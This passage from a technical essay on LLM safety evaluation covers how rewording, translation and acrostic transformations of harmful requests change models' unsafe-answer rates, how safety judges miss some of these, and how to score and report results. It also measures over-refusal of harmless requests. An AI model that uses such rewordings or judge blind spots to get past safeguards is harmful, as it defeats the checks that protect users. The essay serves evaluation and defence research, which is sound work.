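No minimum overlap would accept the valid rewrites and reject the faulty ones. Adding an upper limit removes near-copies, but rewrites that reverse the intent can still pass. For example, "How can I put red wine on a white shirt?" scores 0.82 on the character-based measure that Zhou and colleagues used, and they accepted scores from 0.30 to 0.88. They had a model check intent separately.

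Sentence encoders are meant to compare meanings instead of words, and the evaluator accepts a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the seed reaches a chosen threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that change what a sentence claims but can leave this score high, such as changing which word an adjective describes (as in "white wine on a red shirt"), swapping who does what to whom, and adding a negation. In a negation example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grants, identical except for the words "very well", had a similarity of 0.96. After one was negated, the similarity was 0.98.

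*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tested how much of this is due to shared words. In naturally written texts, word overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for reversals of a statement and 0.06 for faithful restatements. The encoders rated the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. In texts matched for word overlap, the pattern disappeared or flipped, and reversals moved the encoding further than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encodings did reflect meaning, but differences in word overlap had masked this in the naturally written texts.

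A similarity threshold removes the rarest valid rewrites first. A wording is usually rare because it uses words few people would choose, so it shares few words with the canonical phrasing and scores low. A strict threshold leaves ordinary paraphrases, near-copies and some rewrites that reverse the meaning. If a model fails most often on unfamiliar wordings, the filter also removes the rewrites most likely to reveal those failures. AUGMENT, the rewriting framework described in the previous section, has two requirements that exclude rare wordings, because rewrites must have high similarity and also be fairly predictable.

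Choosing the similarity threshold carefully doesn't solve the problem. *SPARTA* (2025), which rewords instructions for image-recognition models, searched for the best threshold on human-labelled pairs. At its chosen threshold of 0.825, only 67% of the accepted pairs were real paraphrases. A lower threshold would admit more rewrites with rare wording, but also more faulty ones. Similarity is still useful for finding duplicates and for comparing rewrites with about the same word overlap.

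### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other, and evaluators can test both directions with a model trained to recognise entailment. Questions are neither true nor false, so evaluators first turn each request into a statement, such as "Someone has red wine on a white shirt and wants to get it out."

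Testing entailment in both directions exposes added and missing details. "The shirt is white cotton" entails "the shirt is white", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a white shirt could be silk. A test of only the first direction would pass this pair. Entailment should also detect the reversals that similarity misses, provided the model reads the sentences correctly.

However, the entailment test is often too strict for rare phrasings because they tend to contain incidental details. Not every red wine is merlot, so "knocked merlot all down my white shirt" fails in one direction even though the person needs the same advice. The test can also be too lenient, because converting a request into a statement may remove a hint about its purpose. If the entailment model can't process Scots, the test can't show whether a Scots rewrite is valid.

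### Asking a model

Unlike a fixed threshold, a language model can assess whether a difference matters. Zhou and colleagues used Claude to check whether each rewrite had the same intent as its seed.

| Rewrite | Intent kept | Rewrites that lost it, out of 370 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.9% | 30 |
| Chinese | 93.8% | 23 |
| English and Chinese mixed | 94.1% | 22 |
| Indirect question | 82.4% | 65 |

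The indirect questions kept the original intent least often because some had become abstract questions that no longer asked for anything harmful. This makes one of the larger effects in the experiment harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to about 70 of the canonical phrasings but only about 25 of the indirect questions. If the 65 faulty rewrites were spread evenly over the seeds, about 12 of them would correspond to those 70 phrasings, and drift in intent would explain at most about a quarter of the fall. If they were concentrated among the seeds that DeepSeek-V3 tended to answer unsafely, drift could explain all of it.

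Claude also judged whether the answers were unsafe. When one model makes both judgments, it can make related mistakes in each. For example, if Claude missed the harm in a mildly worded rewrite, it might report that the rewrite had lost its intent and also miss the harm in the answer. Removing that rewrite would make the remaining results look more reliable than they are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and call the 82.4% approximate. They know of no standard benchmark for testing whether harmful rewrites keep their intent, so nobody can say how accurate such a judge is in general.

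The judge's instructions need to name the likely faults. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tells its reviewers to fail a rewrite that keeps the sensitive words but turns the request into a harmless task, such as correcting grammar or analysing sentiment. For example, "Correct this sentence: how do I gets red wine out of a white shirt?" would fail, because correcting the sentence wouldn't help anyone remove the stain. Reviewers must also fail rewrites whose parts no longer fit together, such as when a poem follows an instruction to analyse a news story.

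### Asking people

People can judge purpose and tone better than an encoder if they know the language or dialect. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on altered but harmless instructions, reviewers first identify the user's goal and the safety precautions a careful agent would take. They then see the original and rewritten instructions with the additions and deletions marked, and consider whether the rewrite keeps the goal, whether a real user might write it, and whether it openly requests the harm that the test looks for.

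Marking the changed words makes a small reversal such as "onto" easy to spot, but it helps little with a rare phrasing, where almost every word may be different. For rare phrasings, reviewers could read the rewrite and write down what they think the person wants before they see the seed, then compare their note with the seed.

A rewrite can keep the original intent even if people are unlikely to phrase it that way. The request to "banish claret", for example, is obviously odd but keeps the intent. Morris and colleagues measured naturalness by asking people to pick out computer-altered texts from a mixture. People were right 69% of the time for the original synonym program and 59% with stricter limits, where guessing would give 50%. Evaluators should record naturalness and use it when they estimate how common a wording is, but they should not reject every odd rewrite, because the purpose is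 to test rare phrasings.

Average ratings can also hide a problem. Four reviewers who rate a rewrite 5, 5, 5 and 1 give it an average of 4, enough to pass the standard that Morris and colleagues propose. But the fourth reviewer may be the only one who noticed a missing detail or who speaks the dialect.

### Checking the answer

After the tested model responds, the judge should compare the response with the seed as well as the rewrite. Suppose the seed asks for instructions for getting red wine out of a white shirt, and the rewrite is "What would someone do about red wine on a white shirt?" The response "Most people would take it to a cleaner" answers the rewrite but doesn't give the instructions that the seed asked for. If the seed were harmful, a response like this shouldn't count as unsafe.

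As part of their scoring, Golchin and Wetter generate a description of the harmful aim for each seed. The judge rates every response against that description on two five-point scales, one for how unsafe the response is and one for how usable its details would be in the real world. An attack counts as successful only if the response reaches at least the third-highest level on both. If a rewrite has lost the original aim, the response gets a safer rating, so drift lowers the success rate instead of raising it.

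The usability rating reduced the average success rate on the first set of rewrites only slightly, from 88.2% to 87.5% for AdvBench and from 80.7% to 79.1% for HarmBench. Either nearly all the unsafe answers were usable, or the judge rated too many of them as usable. The judge, GPT-5.1, also wrote the rewrites, which is a reason for caution, although Golchin and Wetter compared its ratings with people's.

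Checking the answers doesn't make it unnecessary to check the rewrites, because the two checks lead to different decisions.

| | Answer supplies what the seed asked for | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite keeps the intent | Count as unsafe | Count as safe |
| Rewrite loses the intent | Report separately | Leave out |

An evaluator who checked only the answers would count the bottom right cell as safe behaviour, so poor rewrites would make the model look better. Cases in the bottom left cell are uncommon but possible, since a model may guess the intent behind a vague question and answer accordingly.

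Some responses are hard to label as safe or unsafe even when the seed is available. Translating a request for instructions doesn't supply the instructions, but a faithful translation of propaganda reproduces the harm because the harm is in the text itself. Yang and colleagues therefore label translations of such text unsafe unless the response clearly puts it in a critical or similarly safe context. In one of their examples, a model translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. One automated judge labeled the response safe and another unsafe. It is unsafe under their policy, but many people would see nothing wrong with translating the sentence, so a benchmark has to state its rule for such cases.

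### How to measure agreement with the judge

Most responses in a safety test are safe, so two judges can agree on nearly everything and still disagree about which answers are unsafe. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When Zhou and colleagues compared two model judges on 250 responses, the judges agreed on 95.2%. The first labelled 21 responses unsafe and the second labelled 19. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "unsafe" for 0.6% of the responses and "safe" for 84.6%, so chance agreement is 85.3%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. A judge that called every response safe would have agreed with the second judge on 92.4% of them, but with a kappa of 0.

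Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers that are unsafe. A judge that labels 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers correctly has a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are unsafe, but only 0.73 if 8% are. Zhou and colleagues included extra unsafe answers in the sample that a person labelled so that there would be enough to check. As a result, the overall kappa of 0.86 can't be compared directly with the 0.67 between the two models.

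The human check covered three groups of responses.

| Language of the request | Responses | Kappa for unsafe answers | Kappa for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 55 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mixed | 55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement is no worse outside English. The figures there are lower, but the samples are too small to show whether the difference is real. If half the responses in each group were unsafe, a kappa of 0.92 would mean about 3 disagreements in 75 responses, and 0.82 about 5 in 55. The English figure also doesn't show whether the judge did equally well on canonical phrasings and indirect questions.

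A judge that agrees with humans on ordinary responses may not agree with them on unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels for 6,442 samples from tests that used attacks. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance, and they substantially overestimated how often the attacks worked. Most rare phrasings are less extreme than attacks, so a judge may do better on them, but a good kappa on plain requests doesn't show that it will.

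### How much the judge can change the result

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the measured harmful rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (April 2026) tested 12 versions of one judge's instructions, and DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Half the versions told the judge to assess each claim in a response, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of the 12 also gave the judge the role of an expert. Most of the range came from rewording the instructions rather than from either of these deliberate changes. GPT-4.1's harmful rate varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

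Copyright requests account for much of the instability. They made up a quarter of the test, and their average harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a judge's verdict may depend on small cues. Zhou and colleagues used requests about physical harm, computer misuse, fraud and violence, so their results are probably less exposed to this problem than the headline range suggests.

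The study had no human labels, so it can't show which instructions were most accurate. It does show that an evaluator needs to use the same instructions for the canonical phrasings and the rewrites, since changing the instructions could by itself produce a difference larger than most effects of wording.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to transformed Chinese requests. About 20% of the responses were unsafe according to the reference labels. The first two columns of figures show the share of unsafe answers that each judge detected and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flagged. The last column follows from them:

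measured rate = detected × true rate + wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate).

| Judge | Detected | Wrongly flagged | Unsafe rate it would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful cases counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful cases counted as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 24% |
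| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

The same responses would thus get an unsafe rate of 7% to 64%. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the reference rate of 20% partly because its errors cancel out. It missed over a third of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged an even larger number of safe ones.

Errors also depended on the type of rewrite. Acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message, produced the most unsafe answers, but none of the judges detected more than about a quarter of them. A benchmark that used one of these judges would have reported a low rate of unsafe answers for the rewrites that worked best.

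The reference labels depend partly on language models. Three models labelled every response, and a fourth settled disagreements. Experts checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases in which all three disagreed. If all three models made the same mistake, it could remain in the unanimous cases that experts didn't check. Many of the transformations are deliberate attacks, so the judges would probably do better on dialect or slang.

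Beyer and colleagues found similar differences when they compared two popular judges on over five million responses. The gap in measured success reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. For a benchmark of rewrites, the equivalent is about 100 hand-checked responses for each type of rewrite. A random sample of 100 would contain few unsafe answers if the rate is low, so the sample should include extra responses that the judge labelled unsafe.

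### A checking procedure

No single check is good enough, but evaluators can first sort the rewrites with quick checks and then have people review the difficult cases. This order also keeps the tested model's behaviour from influencing which rewrites stay in the benchmark.

1. For each seed, write down what the person wants, how specific the request is, how much harm a full answer could do, and what purpose it suggests.
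2. Use word overlap to remove copies of the seed. Do not set a minimum similarity.
3. Have a model compare each rewrite with the written description and give a separate verdict on each of the four points. It should be neither the model that wrote the rewrites nor the one that will judge the answers.
4. Have people who know the language or dialect review every rewrite that the model doubts and a random sample of those it accepts. Ask them whether the meaning is the same, and record separately whether anyone would write it that way.
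5. Correct or remove faulty rewrites, report how many of each type were lost, and fix the final set before sending anything to the tested model.
6. Judge every answer against the seed, with the same judge and the same published instructions for all wordings.
7. Have at least two people label about 100 answers for each type of rewrite without seeing the judge's labels. Report kappa, the share of unsafe answers the judge missed and the share of safe answers it flagged. If these differ much between types, have people label more of the answers or change the judge, then judge all the answers again.

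## How should results from many phrasings become one score?

Evaluators should publish two scores rather than one, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The average over wordings describes the risk from people who send one request, and the union rate describes the risk from people who keep trying. Evaluators should also publish matching figures for refusals of harmless requests.

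### Four ways to combine the same answers

Suppose a benchmark has N seeds in K wordings each, and wording 1 is the canonical phrasing. Let yᵢₖ be 1 if the model fails on wording k of seed i, and 0 otherwise. Let wᵢₖ be the share of people with intent i who use wording k, counting only the tested wordings, so that the shares for each seed add up to 1. Then

canonical rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ₁,

plain average = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ yᵢₖ,

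usage-weighted average = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ yᵢₖ,

union rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ yᵢₖ.

The last term, maxₖ yᵢₖ, is 1 if the model fails on at least one wording of the seed.

In this invented example, the failures are refusals of harmless requests.

| Request | Plain English (90% of users) | Slang (8%) | Scots (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine on a white shirt | answered | answered | refused |
| Limescale in a kettle | answered | refused | refused |
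| Mould on a wall | refused | answered | answered |
| A squeaky hinge | answered | answered | answered |

The model refuses one of the four canonical phrasings, or 25%. It refuses four of the 12 prompts, so the plain average is 33%. The usage-weighted average is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.90 + 0) / 4, or 25.5%, because few people use the slang or Scots versions. The union rate is 75%, because the model refuses at least one wording of every question except the one about the hinge.

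| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Canonical rate | How often the model fails on the benchmark's own text |
| Plain average | How often it fails on a wording picked at random from the tested set |
| Usage-weighted average | How often it fails when ordinary users send a request once |
| Union rate | The share of intents for which someone who tries every tested wording would see a failure |

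In a plain average, the evaluator sets the weights by choosing the wordings. Two of the five wordings that Zhou and colleagues tested contain Chinese, so their plain average weights the results as if 40% of requests were fully or partly in Chinese.

### The scores for five real models

The next table applies three of these scores to the harmful requests in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The averages are calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the study.

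| Model | Canonical rate | Plain average | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

The canonical rate is below the union rate for all five models, but it is below the average for only the two GPT models. Whether benchmarks overstate safety therefore depends on whether the canonical rate is compared with the union rate or the average. For someone who picks one of these five wordings at random, the canonical phrasing made the other three models look less safe than they were.

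A rewrite that softens a harmful request lowers the average, but it can't cancel a failure under another wording, which the union rate still counts. DeepSeek-V3's average is low partly because of the indirect questions, some of which no longer asked for anything harmful. Without them, its average rises from 15.7% to 18.0%, while its union rate only falls from 25.1% to 24.9%.

Nobody has usage data for these wordings, so any weighted average has to use invented shares. Suppose that on an English-language service 70% of people use the canonical phrasing, 20% the paraphrase and 10% the indirect question. The weighted rate is then 7.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 80% of people on another service write in Chinese and 20% mix Chinese and English, the rates are 12.3% and 7.5%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is safer there.

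An evaluator with access to real traffic doesn't need to estimate the weights. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations at random, so common intents and wordings appeared about as often as people used them. The weighted rate is then the share of failures in the sample. Across three releases and 20 kinds of failure, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

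Individual predictions could still be far off. A form of cheating called calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than the predicted 1.7. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product, not from changes in what people wrote. The sample also excluded Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive requests, so it could under-represent the wordings that matter most for harm.

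### Doesn't a union always grow?

Adding a wording can raise a union rate but never lower it, so an evaluator could make almost any model look dangerous by testing enough wordings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same point about repeated attempts. If a prompt has a probability p of failing each time, the probability of at least one failure in K tries is

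1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks. One had 392 tries per request and a success rate of 89%, while the other had one try and a success rate of 31%. Because the number of tries differed, the comparison can't show which attack works better.

To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, but the result shows that a union over phrasings needs a control that repeats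 the original request the same number of times.

The noise floor provides this control. An evaluator sends the canonical phrasing K times and subtracts the union over the repeats from the union over the K wordings:

effect of wording = union over K wordings − union over K repeats.

The repeats added no failures for either GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, so the effect of wording is the share of newly unsafe seeds, 9.2 and 6.2 points respectively. At a higher temperature, the repeats would probably add failures, and ignoring them would exaggerate the effect of wording.

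The union can be much larger when each wording is tried several times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful output in 100 tries for 11% of the original queries. With the most harmful rewrite of each query, the figure was 61%. Extra tries may explain part of the difference, because each rewrite had 100 tries and only the worst rewrite counted. Predicting failures over far larger numbers of requests requires other methods.

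Using a fixed, stated set of wordings also keeps union rates comparable. The evaluator chooses the set before testing, uses it for every model, and reports the number of wordings and responses per wording with the result, as in "20% over five wordings, one response each". That figure can't be compared with 30% over ten wordings. Every seed should also have the same number of wordings, since a seed that lost two rewrites in quality checks has fewer chances to fail.

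### How many wordings are enough?

Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of the five-wording union an evaluator would find with fewer wordings. They tried every possible subset of the five and averaged the results across models.

| Wordings tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failing seeds found | 53% | 73% | 85% | 93% | 100% |

The 53% figure is for a wording chosen at random. The canonical phrasing did slightly better, finding 58% of the failing seeds on average, from 44% for GPT-4o to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.

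Zhou and colleagues suggest a budget of roughly three wordings, but the curve can't support that advice for other sets. It reaches 100% at five only because they tested five. With ten wordings, it would reach 100% at ten and probably be lower at five. They also point out that the five aren't a random sample of what people write.

A seed that fails under only one of the five wordings is missed by one of the five possible sets of four wordings. If four wordings miss 7% of the failing seeds on average, then about 35% of all failing seeds must have failed under just one wording. Because so many failures depend on a single wording, a sixth wording would probably reveal more, though the curve can't show how many.

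### What tests of knowledge measure

Researchers who test factual knowledge and mathematics have developed similar scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and calculated five kinds of accuracy.

| Measure | A question's contribution | Closest safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 1 if the original wording gets a correct answer | 1 − canonical rate |
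| Average accuracy | Share of wordings with a correct answer | 1 − plain average |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 1 if the most frequent result is correct | None in common use |
| Maximum capability | 1 if any wording gets a correct answer | Share of seeds with at least one safe answer |
| Reliable capability | 1 if every wording gets a correct answer | 1 − union rate |

Maximum capability is useful in a knowledge test because one correct answer is good evidence that a model has the information. One safe answer is much less reassuring if another wording gets harmful help. The majority vote has the same problem, since it would count a seed as safe even if two of its five wordings got unsafe answers.

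Average accuracy usually stayed within five points of the original and never moved by more than 7.3. Results for individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues measured a *mismatch rate*, the share of questions on which the original result differs from the majority result, and a *non-determinism rate*, the share with at least two different results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B's original and majority-vote accuracy were both 16.9%, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Some of these mismatches were changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect accuracy.

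They also calculated separate *flip rates* for correct answers that the majority vote overturns and wrong answers that it corrects. A safety benchmark can separate newly unsafe seeds from newly safe ones in the same way.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the instability in the strongest models. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on school maths fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while Llama 3 8B's barely changed. But even their looser checks excluded many ways real people write, so they consider their figures lower bounds.

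A safety benchmark should also show how many failing seeds fail on every phrasing. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested five paraphrases of each dual-use request (one with both legitimate and harmful uses). Averaged across models, 53.2% of the sets got only safe answers, 21.4% only unsafe ones and 25.4% a mixture. The union rate is the sum of the last two, 46.8%. A developer would probably treat these two groups differently, because the model needs a better response to the whole request when every answer is unsafe and more consistent behaviour when the answers are mixed.

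### Do models keep their rank?

If rewording raised every model's failure rate by a similar amount, a benchmark with one wording could still show which model was safer. The best evidence for stable rankings comes from research outside AI safety. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

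The rankings hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points can leave models that far apart in the same order. Models with similar scores are more likely to switch places.

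The safety evidence is mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the canonical rate and the plain average rank the five models in the same order. The union rate moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from third safest to last, which gives a tau of 0.6 with that order. The change is smaller than it looks, because only one failing seed out of 370 separated Pro from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the canonical phrasing. But Pro's union included 27 more seeds than Flash's, which is a much clearer difference.

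Translation changed the rankings more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 HarmBench requests and on variants of them in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% on the English originals to 13.7% on the translated variants, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 13.0%, the highest in English, to 5.3%. The two rankings agree only weakly, with a Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, of about 0.3.

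Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful details in each request with placeholders, translated the rest and filled in new details, so the variants could differ in what they requested as well as in language. Their result is good evidence that English scores don't predict multilingual safety, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone.

The judge can change how models rank even when their responses stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, the rankings under 12 versions of the judge's instructions had an average tau of 0.89. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while several in the middle swapped. A judge can also make one model look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that labels 80% of each system's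 responses correctly. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss unsafe answers from the first system and flag safe answers from the second.

So a large gap between models on a canonical benchmark probably indicates a real difference for similar English requests, but a small gap doesn't. Neither shows which model has the lower union rate or is safer in another language.

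### What to report

Confidence intervals should use the seed, not the response, as the unit. Answers to five rewrites of one seed request tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than answers to five unrelated requests. The correct margin of error on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.2% average is somewhere between 1.4 points, the margin if all 1,850 responses were independent, and 3.1 points, the margin if each seed got the same label in all five wordings.

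A *bootstrap* by seed gives the interval for the score. The evaluator draws 370 seeds at random, allowing repeats and keeping all five answers to each seed together, then recalculates the score. The evaluator does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* uses the same method for its 262 prompts, but draws whole families of prompts, of which there are 34.

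Zhou and colleagues applied this method to the gap between the union rate and the worst single wording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 12.9 points (interval 9.5 to 15.7). Such intervals don't account for uncertainty about the judge or the choice of wordings, so evaluators should, if possible, also publish the range of results under several versions of the judge's instructions.

The same table needs to show how often the model refuses harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench variants, but it refused 31.8% of the matching harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that this refusal rate may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

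The table below shows an example report for three of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Each model responded once, at temperature 0, to each of five wordings of 370 harmful and 250 harmless seeds, and Claude judged the responses. All figures are percentages, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The intervals for the first three rates are calculated from the published results. The intervals for the plain average assume that all five answers to a seed agree, so they are probably too wide.

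| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, canonical phrasing | 7.6 (5.3–10.7) | 14.9 (11.6–18.9) | 18.9 (15.3–23.2) |
| Unsafe, plain average | 8.8 (6.3–12.1) | 10.2 (7.5–13.7) | 15.7 (12.4–19.8) |
| Unsafe, union of five wordings | 16.8 (13.3–20.9) | 27.8 (23.5–32.6) | 25.1 (21.0–29.8) |
| Unsafe, usage-weighted average | no usage data | no usage data | no usage data |
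| Newly unsafe in a rewrite | 9.2 (6.7–12.6) | 13.0 (9.9–16.8) | 6.2 (4.2–9.2) |
| Newly unsafe in five repeats (noise floor) | 0 (0–1.0) | not measured | 0 (0–1.0) |
| Harmless, newly refused in a rewrite | 6.0 (3.7–9.7) | 10.0 (6.9–14.3) | 18.0 (13.7–23.2) |
| Harmless, refused in canonical phrasing | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Without a noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers can't tell how much of its high union rate comes from chance. They also can't calculate the average or union for over-refusal without the canonical refusal rates for harmless requests. DeepSeek-V3 newly refused three times as many harmless requests as GPT-4o-mini, but its total number of refusals for these requests could be more or less than three times GPT-4o-mini's.

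## How can failures too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate lower rates, researchers either make failures more common in the test and then correct the estimate for that change, or extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest requests in a much larger set. Both methods can work when the test requests resemble real use, but their estimates can be far off if people change how they ask.

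### What zero failures can show

Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and get no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1,000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.3%. For n requests, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*.

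*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. Some of the figures in the table come from that paper, and the rest follow from the same formulas.

| Requests, none with a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 59% |
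| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 12,000 (AILuminate) | 0.025% | under 0.001% |

A model that fails on one harmful request in a thousand would get a perfect score on StrongREJECT almost three times out of four. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites the paper reviewed has 2,100.

These limits assume the requests are independent. If near-duplicates in AdvBench are counted only once, its 520 items reduce to the 207 mentioned earlier, and the limit rises from 0.57% to 1.4%. The limits also assume the judge detects every failure, and they double if it misses half of them.

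Medical researchers use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient had in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The true rate can be far below the limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies following the rule may list an unobserved side effect as more common than it is.

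Evaluators can't use a test to rank two models that both have perfect scores on it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for a model before and after additional training. Two thousand responses from each version typically contain no failures, so evaluators can't tell from them whether the training made failures rarer.

Measuring a rare failure rate directly takes many responses. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses, evaluators need to generate and judge about a million responses.

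Published results often lack the information needed even for the rule of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without the number of tests might be rounded. Four failures in 1,000 tests would also round to 0%. Reported numbers of tests aren't always comparable either. One OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times.

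### From a rate to a number of failures

A failure rate of one in a million over a million requests gives one expected failure. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

There is a 37% chance of no failures, but sometimes there are two or more, which brings the average to one.

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 1,000 tests could still give anywhere from zero to about 3,000 unsafe answers to a million harmful requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to appear once the public uses a model.

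The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of requests, using three definitions. The strictest, which corresponds to the unsafe compliance rate, counts only harmful answers. A broader one adds other non-refusals, and the broadest also includes gibberish.

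### How much usage is in wordings nobody has seen?

Evaluators with a log of real requests can estimate how many future requests will use wordings that aren't in it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War, when they were working on German ciphers. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

unseen share ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of requests in the log and n₁ is the number of wordings that occur exactly once.

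This works because the next request should have about the same chance of being new as the last request in the log had. The last request was new when it arrived if its wording occurs only once in the log. Any of the n requests could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one was new is n₁/n.

Here is a typical sample of 100 requests from the invented example in which the shirt question has 1,000 wordings.

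| How often a wording occurs | Wordings | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 50 | 50 |
| Twice | 7 | 14 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| More than three times | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 63 | 100 |

The estimate is 50/100, which matches the true unseen share of about half given earlier. An evaluator wouldn't know the true share. In a sample of 1,000 requests, about 209 wordings would occur once, and the unseen share would be 21%. Collecting ten times as many requests reduces the unseen share by a little more than half.

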